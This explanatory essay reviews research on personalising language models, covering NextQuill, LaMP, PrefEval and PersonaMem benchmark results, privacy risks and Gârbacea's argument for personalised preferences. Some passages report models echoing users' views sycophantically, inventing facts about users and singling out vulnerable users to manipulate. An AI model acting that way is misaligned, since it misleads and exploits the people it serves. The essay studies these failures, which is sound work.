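Only some of the words in a person's writing reflect who they are. Almost anyone reviewing a film might name its lead actor, but only one reviewer might end every review with the same joke. Zhao, You and colleagues (2025), in *NextQuill*, separate the two by predicting each word twice, once with the user's history $h$ and once without it. The difference for token $y_t$ is

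$$\Delta_t=p(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})-p(y_t\mid x,\varnothing,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\varnothing$ means no history.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the economist has written an explanation of inflation. The model gives "prices" a probability of 0.60 with the economist's history and 0.58 without it, so the history barely changes the prediction. It gives "expectations" a probability of 0.20 with the history and 0.03 without it, a difference of 0.17. NextQuill treats a token as reflecting the user if the difference is above 0.05, and gives such tokens seven to nine times as much weight in training as the others. It also trains the model on the difference itself, which rewards the model for learning what the history adds to its predictions.

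On Amazon book reviews, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40% higher on word overlap with the real reviews than the same model trained on the same histories in the ordinary way. The advantage was 6% with a 7-billion-parameter model, so it may be small for the much larger models in commercial assistants.

The method uses a person's history as an imperfect stand-in for the person. If someone has reviewed 50 crime novels, their history makes the word "detective" more likely, but that may reflect the books more than the reviewer.

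### Do people want more of their own writing?

NextQuill and most of LaMP's tasks reward a model for matching something the user wrote. This is still next-token prediction, but for one writer instead of many. It suits drafting an email or a post that the user will send under their own name, but it is the wrong target for answering the user's questions. A model that perfectly imitated a novice would explain inflation as the novice would, which wouldn't help a novice who asked because they don't understand it.

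Even in writing tasks, a person's past text may not show what they want. Someone who asks for help with a job application may hope it won't sound like them. A text also often has to be useful to someone other than its writer. LaMP's headline task, for example, tests whether a model can match a journalist's style, but not whether readers like the headline. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measures of generated text leave out the user.

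Some of the improvement on LaMP also has little to do with the individual user. The table gives results for a small model trained on four of the tasks. The score for citation prediction is the share of correct choices between two papers, and the other scores measure word overlap with what the user wrote.

| Task | No examples | A random example from anyone | Best examples from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
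| Predicting a citation | 51.8% | 53.9% | 73.4% |
| Email subject lines | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.587 |
| News headlines | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.186 |
| Rewording tweets | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

For email subject lines, nearly half the gain came from seeing any example, even a stranger's. The example presumably showed the model what a subject line in that collection looks like. Citation prediction gives better evidence of personalisation, because a stranger's example hardly helped there.

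### Remembering a preference and acting on it

Other tests check whether a model follows preferences that users have mentioned. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PrefEval. It contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, separated by unrelated conversation, with each preference expressed in three ways. The requests are designed so that an ordinary answer would probably conflict with the preference. For example, a user might say that they don't like jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans.

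With only ten exchanges in between, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences often helped a lot, as these results for restaurant recommendations show.

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
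| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

In short conversations, Gemini 1.5 Pro could evidently find the user's preference but didn't use it without a reminder. In long ones, the reminder no longer helped. All three models are obsolete, so the percentages don't describe current models, but later tests have also found that models can identify a preference and still fail to apply it.

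*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark in which simulated users change over as many as 60 conversations. One user likes pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy. The model has to choose the best of four replies, and the wrong ones use outdated or irrelevant facts. Leading models at the time, such as GPT-4.5, chose correctly in about half of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. They were better at recalling why a preference had changed (72% on average) than at making recommendations that fitted the current preference (43%).

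Newer tests use longer histories. *DynamicMem* (2026) gives each simulated user over two million tokens of app records and tests the system at five points in time, so that it gets credit only if it has replaced facts that are no longer true. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses histories for 200 users, built from more than a million anonymised social media interactions. Each history covers social media, chatbot conversations and a calendar. Its tasks include answering questions, ranking posts, replying to friends and deciding when to stay silent.

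The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the records, scored 53.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when it read the whole history, about 410,000 tokens for each request. Replacing the history with a written memory of a few thousand tokens greatly reduced how much the models had to read and changed what they were good at.

| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, short memory | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, short memory |
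|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised answer to a question | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Finding an old post from a vague description | 48.8 | 6.2 | 39.4 | 25.9 |
| Answering a general question without personal facts | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Keeping quiet about a sensitive event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |

A summary seems to make someone's general tastes easier to use, but it loses details. No single form of memory was best at everything, so a product would probably need both a summary and a way to search the original records.

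These scores don't show how satisfied real people would be, because the users were artificial and couldn't be asked whether an answer was useful. The researchers pooled the records of about ten similar people at a time and drew users from each pool. GPT-5.5 wrote the users' personalities, messages and chatbot conversations. For many tasks, a language model also judged the answers.

### Personal facts in the wrong place

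Using a true fact about a user can make an answer worse. *PersonaMem-v3* gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in facial surgery. Its third row in the table tests for such irrelevant facts. GPT-5.5 did worse on these questions with the short memory than with the full history, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better. So memory doesn't always make the problem worse, but a developer can't assume it's harmless.

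Sensitive facts caused more trouble. When the history contained something like a miscarriage or a job loss, the systems' scores for not mentioning it ranged from 38.0 to 77.3. The systems also had difficulty when users hadn't asked for anything. When there was no good reason to interrupt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.4 for staying silent, but every version of GPT-5.5 scored below 50.

Models also sometimes invent facts about the user. In one test, a small task required a fact that the user had never shared. Given the user's full history, GPT-5.5 scored 89.0 for handling this properly and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47.0.

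Personal context can also increase sycophancy. Steinhardt reported that large models were more likely to echo a user's views when given clues about the user, and a stored profile can supply such clues in every conversation. Jiang and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of over-personalisation, but their tests of over-personalisation cover only irrelevant, repetitive and socially inappropriate uses of personal facts.

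Users start to lose privacy before the model answers, because the company has to hold their profiles. Salemi and Zamani call their methods privacy-preserving because no user's data affects another user's answers, a real but limited protection. The company can also infer things that users never said. To build *PersonaMem-v3*, the researchers had a language model look for hidden concerns, including health anxieties, money worries and medical treatments, in the hashtags of posts that people had viewed or liked. Nobody could check whether these guesses were true, and even a wrong guess about someone's health could harm them.

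### Gârbacea's case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that despite such risks, developers should stop training models on everyone's preferences combined. A combined reward suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the model becomes direct. Someone in the minority on several such questions gets an answer that is wrong for them in several ways.

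The paper also cites Arrow's theorem, a result in economics about the limits of combining people's rankings. Gârbacea admits that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models and uses it only to support the point that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement. The Borda count result for standard training supports this point more directly, since it shows which judgement developers are making.

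The paper claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making things worse for the majority. Whether this is true depends on how accurately the system predicts what each user wants. In the inflation example, if the system stops giving everyone the plain answer and instead guesses which answer each user wants, with 90% accuracy, experts benefit a lot but the figure for novices falls from 0.90 to 0.81. The average rises, even though most users are slightly worse off.

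Gârbacea says that personalised models do 15% to 30% better than others on LaMP, as evidence of the benefits, but the original paper doesn't give that range. It reports average gains of 23.5% for a model trained on the tasks and 12.2% for models used without such training, which is closer to how most people use an assistant. In the second setting, profiles made models slightly worse at rewording tweets. None of these figures measures user satisfaction, since the tasks mostly compare a model's output with what the user wrote or chose.

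### Where personalisation should stop

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which divides a model's behaviour into three categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Questions of value, sensitive subjects, vulnerable or distressed users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, refusal to help harm others |

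The idea is that people may choose freely where the effects fall mainly on themselves. The level at which a model explains inflation to them is clearly such a choice. Users should also be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

Other cases are harder to classify. One accurate account of a recent rise in prices might emphasise government spending, while another might emphasise company profits. Giving each reader the version that matches their politics changes only the emphasis, but could leave two people with very different ideas of what happened.

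Kirk, who led the PRISM study, had proposed limits on personalisation with three co-authors in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). Their scheme deals more with who sets those limits. Law sets restrictions that nobody can remove, companies add their own rules, and users adjust the model within both. The two proposals complement each other, because someone still needs the authority to settle disputes about a list of permitted adaptations.

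Gârbacea answers six objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Current models are good enough | Average satisfaction hides people whom the models serve badly |
| Personalisation needs too much computing and data | Adapters are small, and a few examples can be enough |
| Society needs shared standards | Models can adapt their style and keep common rules on safety and accuracy |
| Detailed profiles enable manipulation | Making everyone follow the majority is also a form of manipulation |
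| Preferences are unstable | Some are stable, and systems can model the others |
| Capability should come first | For many uses, fitting the user is part of performing well |

The reply about cost is convincing for profiles in the prompt but less so for adapters. Salemi and Zamani calculate that a website with 100 million users would need 20 petabytes of storage if each adapter took 200 megabytes, and their adapters hardly helped. The reply about unstable preferences is right in principle, though the PersonaMem results suggest that tracking changes is still difficult.

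The answer to the objection about manipulation is the weakest. A model trained on the majority's preferences may serve other people badly, but it can't exploit one person's weakness without knowing about it. A stored profile would make it easier to find vulnerable users like those the models singled out in Williams and Carroll's experiments. Gârbacea also recommends independent audits and testers who try to make the system manipulate people, and these would answer the objection better than the comparison with majority rule does.

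### Does personalisation isolate people from other views?

A system that learns which opinions someone likes could keep confirming them. Gârbacea calls this a filter bubble and warns that it could be worse with language models than with social media feeds, because a model also analyses and summarises the information it finds. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what people will come to believe over months or years, so a test of whether a model agrees with a user in one conversation can't confirm it.

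The paper's figure on changes in people's writing concerns the opposite danger. The number of essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question rose by nearly 70% after people had used language models heavily. Gârbacea takes this as a sign that models trained on combined preferences make opinions more alike. The figure doesn't show whether personalised models would preserve differences of opinion or exaggerate them.

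*PersonaMem-v3* comes a little closer by testing whether a system stops recommending the same subject after several repetitions. Scores ranged from 59.8 to 84.7. But a feed can change subjects and still present only one side of every argument. Researchers could test whether personalisation isolates people by randomly assigning them a personalised or a general assistant for several months, then asking them to explain the best case for a view they reject.
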